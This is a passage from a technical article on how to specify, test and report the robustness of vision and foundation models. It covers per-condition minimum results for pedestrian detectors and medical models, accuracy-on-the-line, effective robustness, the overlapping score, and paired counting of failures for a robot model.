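This reaches the target of 0.0002 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires $p$ to be at most 0.1, which gives a failure rate of about 0.00005. A detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 5% of images in clear weather and 50% in fog, and a tenth of taxi operations are in fog. Its average miss rate is 9.5%, which meets the requirement. But in fog it has a 39% chance of missing the sign in at least seven of the 12 images, so the system would miss the sign in nearly 4% of all operations, almost 200 times the target. To avoid this, the evaluator has to apply the minimum to each condition separately.

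This means testing requires more images. Pai calculates that measuring the detector's miss rate to within about one percentage point takes at least 26,393 independent images. Applying the same standard to fog would take that many images of fog.

### An illustrative specification

The table shows a specification for a pedestrian detector in a car with automatic braking. All the numbers are invented. The detector must find pedestrians on or beside the road in time for the car to brake, at speeds of up to 70 km/h. The serious errors are missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily.

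| Condition | Share of encounters with pedestrians | Severity range | Harm from a miss (clear daylight = 1) | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 70% | Sun at least 15° above the horizon | 1 | 95% found in time |
| Rain | 12% | Up to 20 mm an hour | 2 | 97.5% found in time |
| Low sun | 8% | Sun below 15°, facing the camera | 2 | 97.5% found in time |
| Night, no streetlights | 8% | Headlights only | 10 | 99.5% found in time |
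| Fog | 2% | Visibility of 50 to 200 m | 10 | 99.5% found in time |
| Printed patch on clothing, in daylight | Depends on the attacker | Up to 30 cm across; attacker has the public encoder but not the finished product | 1 | 95% found in time after every patch tried |
| No pedestrian present | Not applicable | All the weather and light above | Limited separately | At most one false braking per 100,000 km |

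The minimums for missed pedestrians limit the expected harm per encounter, which is the allowed miss rate multiplied by the harm, to at most 0.05 in every condition. If the rule also factored in how often each condition occurs, it would allow more misses in fog because fog is rare, but the people who walk in fog would bear the extra risk.

Neither of the two hypothetical detectors compared earlier would pass. Detector A finds enough pedestrians only in clear daylight, and detector B doesn't find enough in any weather. The detector with the lower expected cost is the better of the two, but it may still not be good enough. The carmaker could then improve the detector or narrow the operating domain, for example by switching the system off in fog and telling the driver.

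### Priorities for medical models

Xian, Baker and colleagues propose a similar approach for medicine in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (npj Digital Medicine, August 2025). Of the more than 50 biomedical foundation models they examined, 31.4% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, reported for 33.3% of the models, was consistent performance across several datasets. This is weak evidence because the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown. Only 9.8% had results on data from external sites.

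Xian and colleagues want developers to write a robustness specification for each task, listing the situations that most need testing. For each situation, developers should identify what degrades the input and which measure of performance needs protection.

To help with this, they set out many categories of robustness. Some are theoretical, such as robustness to natural variation, to malicious changes, to deliberate interventions (a different image background, for example) and to data unlike the training data. They also distinguish average-case from worst-case performance, and consider how performance changes when developers add or remove features or training data. From an engineering perspective, they separate problems that arise during development, such as poisoned training data, from problems in use, and the robustness of individual components from that of a combined system. The remaining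 categories concern applications:

| Category | What the model should cope with |
|---|---|
| Group | Differences between subpopulations of patients |
| Instance | Changes to an individual case that don't alter the right answer |
| Longitudinal | Changes in the data over time |
| Vendor | Different makers of equipment and ways of acquiring images |
| Prevalence-shift | A disease becoming more or less common |
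| Knowledge | Missing or altered facts about medical entities and their relations |
| Uncertainty-aware | Uncertainty in the data or in the model's own workings |
| Behavioral | Continuing interaction with people or other models |

They also give two example specifications. One, for an assistant that writes reports on MRI scans, covers conversations of up to 15 turns, scanners from the top four vendors, differences in contrast and resolution, common imaging artifacts, typing errors and images that aren't MRI scans. The other, for a pharmacy chatbot, includes missing patient information, drug interactions, dosage limits and questions about drugs that don't exist.

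Both examples state when the system may refuse a task. The MRI assistant, for instance, may refuse if the image quality is too low. Refusing is often safer than guessing, but a specification should also limit how often the system may refuse, because a system that refused every scan would be useless even though it made no errors.

The examples are not yet a complete specification because they give no frequencies, severity ranges or minimum results. Two hospitals could test "common imaging artifacts" very differently and both claim to have complied. Xian and colleagues do say that each item should convert into a few quantitative tests. They also argue that, for efficiency, testing the problems developers commonly anticipate in use is sufficient. I would accept that more readily for scanner faults than for attacks, because attackers look for problems nobody anticipated.

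### Letting a language model choose the conditions

A small team may lack the expertise to write a specification and may want to hand part of the work to a language model. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepBench, a tool that does this. The user describes where the images come from and what the task is. GPT-4o then picks suitable corruptions from a fixed list of 16, and the software applies them to the user's images. The researchers ran the selection ten times for each of six domains and kept the corruptions that GPT-4o picked in more than half the runs.

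They then tested CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, which was also trained on images paired with text. The table gives each model's mCE relative to CLIP, which scores 1.00 by definition.

| Domain | What the models had to identify | SigLIP | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Cars, people, trams and trucks | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Handheld photos | 101 kinds of food | 2.21 | 1.92 |
| Manufacturing | 15 kinds of industrial item | 1.16 | 1.16 |
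| Medical | Eight types of medical image | 3.42 | 2.64 |
| People | Seven facial expressions | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Satellite | 15 kinds of scene | 1.77 | 1.75 |

CLIP did best in all six domains, but its lead ranged from slight to very large. In driving, ALIGN was more accurate than CLIP on clean images, 86% to 74%, but lost far more of its accuracy when the images were corrupted. The medical result also shows why a specification should start with the task. The models had to tell a chest X-ray from a knee X-ray, for example, which is very different from diagnosing a patient.

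GPT-4o's choices were stable and mostly sensible. It picked clouds for satellite images and never picked rain for medical ones. Koddenbrock and colleagues checked the choices against their own list of obviously suitable and unsuitable corruptions and found no violations. But this check can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the menu. The menu has no fog, snow or glare, so GPT-4o could not have chosen them, even for driving.

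The prompt's wording is also a problem because it asks for useful "augmentations", which are changes developers make to training images. GPT-4o therefore recommended mirroring faces to increase the variety of a dataset, although a deployed camera would rarely produce a mirrored face.

DeepBench's menu has gaps for medical images too. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested medical models on 40 kinds of image degradation, 28 of them specific to certain types of medical imaging. Of the 15 that did the most damage to models that outline structures in images, nine were specific to medicine. These nine included reflections of light, which DeepBench's menu lacks. It is better to have a language model draft a list of hazards without a fixed menu, and then have people who know the hospital or the road correct it.

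### Why the adapted system needs its own test

No single mix of tests suits every product that shares an encoder. When Koddenbrock and colleagues compared several versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 had an mCE 16% lower than the baseline version's in driving but 51% higher on photographs of food.

Developers also usually change the model before using it. In full fine-tuning, they continue training all of its weights on examples from their own task. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weights and train a small added set, which takes fewer computing resources. Either method can change how robust the model is.

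Fine-tuning can drastically reduce a model's robustness. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one of eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested them on the other seven. A CLIP model trained on about two billion web images averaged 53.5% on these tests before full fine-tuning and 16.1% afterwards. A version trained on 400 million images started lower, at 50.2%, but finished higher, at 19.0%. The losses were worst when the fine-tuning dataset was small, though Hwang and colleagues could not explain why the models with the most initial training lost the most. A buyer who relied on the original model's score would have greatly overestimated the fine-tuned model's robustness.

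Cui and colleagues found that the method of fine-tuning also affects robustness. They adapted two models to outline structures in medical images and measured how well each outline overlapped with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they degraded the images, the score fell by an average of 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning. LoRA lost the most of the methods they compared, and the gap grew as the images got worse. They recommend full fine-tuning where robustness is the priority.

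Other studies, however, favor LoRA. In *MoPET*, Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three encoders to classify medical images. LoRA lost less accuracy than full fine-tuning on two of them. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports that LoRA also held up better at detecting manipulated photographs. The table compares the losses in percentage points, with Cui and colleagues' scores multiplied by 100.

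| Study and model | Loss after full fine-tuning | Loss after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, average of two models | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Doerrich and colleagues, CLIP | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Doerrich and colleagues, DINO | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Doerrich and colleagues, DINOv3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Hwang and colleagues, model trained on two billion images | 38.1 | 3.6 |

The last row compares the model's performance on unfamiliar images before and after fine-tuning, while the other rows compare clean with degraded images after fine-tuning, so it isn't directly comparable with them. It also uses a version of the model already trained on ImageNet. Even so, LoRA isn't always the more fragile choice.

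One possible explanation is that Cui and colleagues' LoRA models needed more training. These models also had the lowest scores on clean images in all five datasets. Cui and colleagues used a learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) of 0.0001, while Doerrich and colleagues raised theirs from 0.0001 to 0.001 for LoRA and similar methods. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so this is only a guess.

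Whichever explanation is right, neither the original encoder's score nor the choice of fine-tuning method reliably predicts how robust the adapted system will be. The evaluator therefore has to test the system that people will use, including its fine-tuned weights, image compression and rules for turning detections into actions, and repeat the tests after retraining.

### How specifications go wrong

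A common mistake is to choose conditions, such as the standard corruptions, because a software library offers them. A model trained on web images may have seen these corruptions already. Li and colleagues easily found similar images by searching a large web dataset for the corruptions' names and related terms.

It is better to start from hazards and then look for ways to simulate them. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong, covering light, air, object, camera and software. They judged 954 entries relevant to changes in a single image. They also examined 50 image changes from two existing libraries and were left with eight after removing unsuitable ones and keeping only one per checklist entry. Even if many of the 954 entries overlap, an evaluator who started from the libraries would probably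 have missed many hazards.

Evaluators also go wrong when they set severity by eye. In Saxena and colleagues' results, a higher setting didn't always do more harm. The same setting can also affect two pictures differently. Hu and colleagues point out that brightening can make an object easier to see in a dark picture but hide it in a pale one.

Hu and colleagues therefore based their severity ranges on experiments in which about 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in altered pictures. They measured visual change on a scale from 0 to 1. For frost, the resulting requirement is that a model's accuracy must not fall when the change is 0.84 or less. The experiments justify this limit, but human ability isn't always the right standard. A pedestrian in fog too thick for any driver to see them is still in danger, and a car that can't detect the pedestrian needs to slow down. For weather, a physical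 measure such as visibility in metres is easier to relate to conditions on the roads where the car will drive.

The third mistake, choosing the threshold after seeing the results, is harder for an outsider to spot. A team whose detector has just found 91% of pedestrians in fog can easily persuade itself that 90% was always enough. SMIRK's developers took their 93% accuracy target from an example in published safety guidance, then checked that their system could reach it. They were open about this, and their system runs only in a simulator. But a target can be achievable without being safe, so Pai's method starts from the failure rate that the whole system can tolerate.

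A dated specification, approved by someone outside the development team, makes later changes visible. Some changes are improvements, as when reviewers of SMIRK's requirements added that the detector must find pedestrians whatever their size or appearance. An evaluator who discovers a new hazard during testing should add it to the specification, record the reason, and test the system on images that nobody used to set the new minimum.

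## Deciding which tests can share one number

A specification with dozens of conditions produces dozens of results, and comparing candidates on all of them is hard. If two tests always rank models in the same order, an evaluator can merge them and lose almost nothing. This is the best argument for a single robustness score. If the models that do best in fog also do best in new hospitals and new countries, one number is enough to choose between them. Researchers found roughly this pattern for many kinds of shift.

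### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They tested each model on images from the same source as its training data and on images that differed in some way. They then plotted each model as a point, with its ordinary accuracy on one axis and its accuracy on the shifted images on the other. For most shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. (The axes use a probit scale, which stretches the extremes, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%.)

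The table shows how well a line fitted some of these results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training images | Shifted test images | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version of the test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with added fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with changed brightness | 0.940 |
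| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, in the region where the model did worst | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, for models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, for models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line. For the shifts near the top of the table, an evaluator who only wanted to rank such models could use ordinary accuracy instead of robustness tests.

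However, even the highest-ranked model may not be accurate enough. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, as Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Someone who must show that a system finds 95% of pedestrians needs to know where the line lies, which requires measuring accuracy on the shifted images.

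The line also failed in a case that matters for safety, detecting tumours in small patches of breast tissue. Miller and colleagues trained models for this task and tested them on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread. The line also fit poorly for random noise on CIFAR-10, with an $R^2$ of only 0.44.

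Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory that accounts for both the line and some of the exceptions. Picture two classes of images as two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$, multiplies their spread by $\gamma$ and pushes their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier built without knowledge of that direction,

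$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. The slope $\alpha/\gamma$ is the same for every classifier, so they all fall on one line. With a slope of 0.7, for example, a clean accuracy of 84% becomes 76%, and 98% becomes 92%.

The theory also allows the line to break in three ways. An attacker can choose the direction of the shift after studying the model. The model's earlier training data can contain information about the shift. Or the shift can change the shape of the clouds as well as their size, as random noise does. Miller and colleagues tested the third explanation by adding noise with the same statistical shape as the images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. A foundation model in a safety-critical product may well meet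 all three conditions, because it was trained on a large part of the web, the product's camera is noisy, and someone may want to fool it.

### Effective robustness

Two tests can correlate simply because better models do better at nearly everything. That correlation is little help in choosing between two candidates with similar clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that removes the effect of clean accuracy. They first fit a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds that expectation:

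$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\bigr)$$

Suppose one model scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. Suppose also that ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy usually score 68% on the shifted images, and those with 90% usually score 80%. The first model's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = +7 points, and the second's is 76 − 80 = −4.

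The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, which matters to a buyer. Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, which is the gain in a model's accuracy on shifted images after a change to its training. A useful change should improve both measures.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. On four test sets of natural photographs collected differently from ImageNet, the clean accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models predicted their accuracy well, with $r^2$ between 0.83 and 1.00. Among the other models, the correlation between effective robustness to artificial changes and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. An average over corruptions, attacks and new photographs would have combined three largely unrelated abilities.

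Adversarially trained models were one exception. They had unusually high effective robustness to small changes between neighbouring video frames, averaging 6.7 points on one dataset, but were generally less accurate on those frames than ordinary models because they started from lower clean accuracy. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, though the gains were small and inconsistent.

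### CLIP's uneven robustness

CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of web images, improved robustness to natural shifts. Fang and colleagues found that it lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual amount. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the improvement extended to other tests. It compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet models of the same design on seven natural shifts, three synthetic ones and 11 attacks. The CLIP models had no extra training on ImageNet and classified each picture by matching it to a list of class names.

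The table gives accuracy in percent for two designs, ResNet-50 and the newer ViT-B/16.

| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| Sketches | 22.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
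| Objects from unusual angles | 35.8 | 39.8 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| Average over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions | 39.2 | 26.7 | 60.1 | 43.9 |
| One attack that uses only the model's outputs | 57.9 | 30.5 | 75.5 | 42.8 |
| A wrong class name written on the picture | 68.7 | 22.6 | 80.1 | 45.6 |

The CLIP version of ResNet-50 averages 47% on the four natural shifts in the table, compared with 39% for the standard version, but 27% on the last three rows, compared with 55%. The last row shows a weakness that standard models barely have. CLIP learned to connect pictures with words, so a word written on a picture can override what the picture shows.

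CLIP's low accuracy on corrupted images partly reflects its lower accuracy on clean ones, which weakens the contrast. Corruptions lowered accuracy by 33 points for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 37 for the standard version. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP and standard models had comparable effective robustness overall on the synthetic shifts and attacks. The contrast is also weaker because CLIP's advantage on natural shifts depends on the architecture. The CLIP version of ViT-B/16 was more accurate than the standard one on only three of the seven natural datasets.

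Fang and colleagues tested five possible reasons why CLIP improved so much on sketches but not on noise, and concluded that the cause was almost entirely the variety of its training images. In one experiment, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained models on those photographs with either captions or class labels. The models trained with captions were no more robust.

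Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) built a classifier to separate natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and ran it on about 200 million web images of the kind used to train CLIP models. At least 7.9% of these, or 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs alone, it did much worse on renditions. Earlier researchers had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of their cleaned dataset was renditions, so CLIP had still learned from many of them.

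Whether two tests can share one score depends partly on the models' training data. For example, drawings are an unfamiliar condition for a model trained on ImageNet but a familiar one for a model trained on the web.

### What holds for current encoders

The main comparison in *DINOv3* allows a rough check on newer encoders. *DINOv3* trains a simple classifier on top of each frozen encoder, using ordinary ImageNet images, and tests it on several shifted datasets. PE, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 score within 0.2 points of one another on ImageNetV2, 1.1 points on renditions and 0.6 points on sketches, but their mean corruption errors range from 19.6 to 30.0.

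The next table gives the correlation between clean accuracy and each shifted result, calculated from the published scores of the nine encoders tested with the same procedure. Franca, the weakest of the nine, strongly affects the correlations, so the last column leaves it out.

| Shifted test | Correlation, nine encoders | Correlation without Franca |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Renditions | 0.98 | 0.95 |
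| Sketches | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Corruptions (low error counted as good) | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Clean accuracy still predicts results on the first two tests well, but it is a poor predictor of results on corruptions, especially among the stronger encoders. Nine encoders are too few for precise estimates, but a buyer usually chooses among a few strong candidates, so the last column is more relevant.

Larger studies also find that different kinds of robustness don't always improve together. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) evaluated 326 image classifiers and measured robustness to attacks, corruptions and unfamiliar styles separately. A larger training set improved most of the qualities measured, particularly accuracy and robustness to corruptions, but it made transformers less robust to attacks. The paper still proposes a single score, which combines the separate measures using weights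 that the user can change.

Some recent evidence favours a single ranking. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that SigLIP 2 was the most robust model in nearly all of its image classification tests, which covered deliberately hard photographs and misleading text. However, a version of CLIP designed for robustness did worse than ordinary CLIP on one set of hard photographs, and SigLIP 2 has the highest corruption error of the three leading encoders in the *DINOv3* comparison. In Koddenbrock and colleagues' people-recognition task, ALIGN was the most accurate model on clean images, but a small amount of noise reduced its accuracy almost to chance.

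Even a single natural test set may combine images that should be scored separately. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found groups of similar images within widely used test sets on which accuracy on the line breaks down. They conclude that the line often results from averaging over mixed examples. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) add, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that many benchmarks leave out the shifts most likely to break it, which are those where shortcuts fail, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relationship can even reverse when training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy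 have lower accuracy on shifted data.

A separate question is whether synthetic tests can replace physical ones. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on pictures rephotographed from a screen or a print. They used each classifier's confidence on digitally corrupted copies to predict which rephotographed pictures it would get wrong. They measured success as the chance of ranking a picture the classifier got wrong as riskier than one it got right, where 0.5 is guessing. The result was 0.85 for screens and 0.80 for prints in mild conditions, but 0.51 in the most extreme print conditions. Synthetic tests can therefore help an evaluator decide which pictures to photograph under mild conditions, but they were almost useless for this in the harshest print conditions.

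As of late 2026, the evidence supports combining results from tests on new photographs of familiar objects into one score, if the aim is to rank broadly similar encoders, but it doesn't support including results from corruption or attack tests in that score.

### The overlapping score

Corruptions themselves may need more than one pool. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) gives a way to check, based on whether learning to handle one corruption helps with another. The researcher trains three copies of the same network: one on clean images, one with corruption 1 added to half of its images and one with corruption 2 added to half. The next step is to test all three on clean images and on both corruptions. Let $R^{m}_{c}$ be the accuracy of network $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy, and let $s$ be the network trained on clean images. The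 overlapping score is

$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{1}_{2} - R^{s}_{2}}{R^{2}_{2} - R^{s}_{2}} + \frac{R^{2}_{1} - R^{s}_{1}}{R^{1}_{1} - R^{s}_{1}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose the clean-trained network keeps 50% of its accuracy under blur and 40% under noise. Training on blur raises these figures to 90% and 60%, and training on noise raises them to 60% and 80%. On noise, blur training gains 20 points and noise training gains 40, a ratio of 0.5. On blur, noise training gains 10 points and blur training gains 40, a ratio of 0.25. The overlapping score is the average, 0.375. A score of 1 would mean the corruptions are interchangeable, and a score of 0 would mean training on either one doesn't help with the other.

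On ImageNet-C, the different kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and corruptions that damage texture, such as noise, blur and pixelation, overlapped significantly. Eight of the benchmark's 15 corruptions damage texture, so its plain average favours models that handle such damage. Two new corruptions had no overlap with any of the 15. One covers the edges of the picture with a plain border, and the other hides part of it behind a plain square. The table shows how four ResNet-50 models trained for robustness did on both new corruptions. The scores are corruption errors, so lower is better. The ImageNet-C average comes from the paper's results for two groups of corruptions.

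| Training method | ImageNet-C average (approx.) | Border | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 70 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT3x3 | 64 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 61 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment has the best average but the worst result on each of the two new corruptions. A buyer worried about mud on a lens might have chosen the wrong model by relying on the average.

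The calculation for ImageNet-C required 30 trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor. Those were small networks, and repeating the exercise with a foundation model would be far more expensive. A cheaper alternative is to correlate the results of existing models:

1. Collect separate results for many models that resemble the candidates, on every test in the specification.
2. Subtract what clean accuracy predicts, as in effective robustness.
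3. Correlate what remains for each pair of tests. Merge tests that rise and fall together and keep the others apart.
4. Check the groups on newer models that played no part in forming them.

The second step can change which tests are grouped together. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applied it to language models and found that the correlation that remained between two tests could be positive for one model and negative for another. The fourth step guards against groups of tests that fit only the models used to form them.

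### What a correlation can't guarantee

A correlation between two tests is only known to hold for the kinds of models it was measured on. In 2020, an evaluator could reasonably have merged scores on ImageNetV2 and sketches, because both tracked clean accuracy among models trained only on ImageNet. But CLIP's ResNet-50 later scored 10 points lower than the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2 and 13 points higher on sketches. A merged score would have shown a small improvement and hidden both changes. The next new training method could also break correlations between tests that hold today.

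A high correlation is also weak evidence against a rare, severe failure. Suppose one test image in 500 shows a traffic light with low sun behind it, and a new model gets every one of these wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so it would still sit almost exactly on the line. Attackers make this worse because they look for such failures and then trigger them repeatedly.

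The carmaker can therefore reasonably merge tests when narrowing 20 encoders down to three. Once it has built its system on one of them, each condition with its own minimum result needs its own test, even if that test agreed perfectly with another on every earlier model.

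## Measuring and reporting each shift separately

When every condition has its own minimum result, the report needs to show whether the system meets each one. The simplest format is a table with one row for each condition in the specification. Each row gives the result on clean input, the result under the shift, the absolute drop (the first minus the second) and the relative drop (the absolute drop as a share of the clean result). It also gives the number of test cases and an interval showing how far chance could have moved the drop. For each important shift, a curve shows how the result changes with severity.

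*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports most of this for a robot. The researchers tested GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In a simulated kitchen, it had to soak a pan, rinse a sink, stack bowls in a cabinet and wash lettuce. The researchers ran 20 versions of each task without shift, then repeated them under four kinds of shift at three severities each. They fixed the severities before testing, so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

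The robot succeeded in 59 of the 80 clean runs, or 73.8%. Every row of the table also covers 80 runs. The relative drops are calculated from the published counts.

| Shift | Success (%) | Absolute drop (points) | 95% interval | Relative drop (%) | New failures | New successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights at 80% | 72.5 | 1.3 | −7.5 to 10.0 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Lights at 60% | 76.3 | −2.5 | −11.2 to 6.2 | −3 | 5 | 7 |
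| Lights at 40% | 71.3 | 2.5 | −7.5 to 12.5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Camera turned, up to 2° | 73.8 | 0.0 | −6.3 to 7.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Camera turned, up to 6° | 55.0 | 18.8 | 6.3 to 31.3 | 25 | 21 | 6 |
| Camera turned, up to 10° | 60.0 | 13.8 | 2.5 to 25.0 | 19 | 18 | 7 |
| Starting position, small change | 66.3 | 7.5 | −3.8 to 18.8 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Starting position, medium change | 58.8 | 15.0 | 3.8 to 26.3 | 20 | 19 | 7 |
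| Starting position, large change | 47.5 | 26.3 | 15.0 to 36.3 | 36 | 24 | 3 |
| Mild blur | 55.0 | 18.8 | 6.3 to 31.3 | 25 | 22 | 7 |
| Medium blur | 22.5 | 51.3 | 38.8 to 63.8 | 69 | 44 | 3 |
| Strong blur | 0.0 | 73.8 | 63.8 to 82.5 | 100 | 59 | 0 |

The 12 success rates average 55%, which doesn't show that strong blur stops the robot completely. The measurements are also uncertain. Turning the camera by up to 10° seems to do less harm than turning it by up to 6°, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. The smallest camera turn caused no measured drop, but that result is compatible with a real loss of 7.5 points.

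A single row can still hide a weakness, because each row averages over four tasks. The large change in starting position lowered success by 55 points for rinsing the sink and by only 5 for soaking the pan. If the specification has separate minimums for different tasks, the report needs separate rows for those tasks.

### Counting new failures and new successes

The last two columns come from paired counting. Wang and colleagues ran each episode with and without the shift, keeping the task, the objects, the starting state and the model's random seed the same. They counted episodes that changed from success to failure, $N_{S\to F}$, separately from those that changed from failure to success, $N_{F\to S}$. With $N$ pairs, the drop in the success rate is

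$$\Delta SR = \frac{N_{S\to F} - N_{F\to S}}{N}$$

The smallest camera turn changed the outcome of one episode in ten, but the net change in success rate was (4 − 4)/80 = 0, which on its own could suggest that the turn had no effect. Dimming the lights to 60% changed 12 outcomes and slightly raised the success rate. Strong blur led to 59 new failures and no new successes.

A new success doesn't mean that the shift helps, as Wang and colleagues point out. These tasks can last more than a thousand steps, and a tiny difference early on may decide whether the gripper catches the rim of a bowl. For the same reason, some of the new failures may have little to do with the particular shift. An evaluator can check this by repeating the clean episodes with different random seeds. If about 8 of 80 outcomes also change in those repeats, the camera turn probably didn't cause the changes.

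Pairing is easy for an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture, because the evaluator can test it on the original images and on degraded copies of them. Pairing is often impossible for natural shifts. A new hospital has different patients, who may be harder to diagnose than those in the original test set, so the scanner may not be the cause of a lower score there. The report should therefore mark each row as paired or unpaired.

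It also helps to record how far the system got before it failed. Mild blur and the 6° camera turn lowered success by the same amount, but 36% of the new failures under blur came before the robot completed the first step of its task, compared with 19% under the camera turn. For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent is recording whether it found the pedestrian late or not at all.

### When absolute and relative drops disagree

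Absolute and relative drops can rank models in opposite orders. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict where road users will move next. These models use tracked positions and road maps rather than images, but the drops are calculated the same way. For one test, they scored traffic scenes for safety relevance and kept the highest-scoring 15% out of training. The table gives the share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path, which they count as a collision.

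| Model | Familiar scenes (%) | Withheld scenes (%) | Absolute rise (points) | Relative rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 45 |
| Wayformer | 5.2 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 27 |
| MTR | 5.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 28 |
| SceneTransformer | 6.4 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 21 |
| Simple baseline | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 8 |

AutoBot's collision rate rose the most in relative terms but was the lowest on both sets of scenes. The relative rise was large mainly because the starting rate was so low. Navarro and colleagues conclude that relative degradation alone can be misleading.

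The simple baseline, which receives no information about the road or other road users, had the smallest rise by either measure, but it was a very poor predictor. On the withheld scenes, the best of its six predictions for each scene ended an average of 11 metres from the right place, compared with 2.4 metres for Wayformer. A model can seem stable under a shift because it already performed poorly without it.

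The absolute drop can also mislead. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot models under 22 kinds of disturbance. UniVLA's success rate fell from 79.0% to 39.7%, while AVA-VLA's fell from 95.0% to 49.7%. UniVLA lost fewer points (39.3 compared with 45.3), but it lost a larger share of its successes and succeeded less often than AVA-VLA both with and without disturbance.

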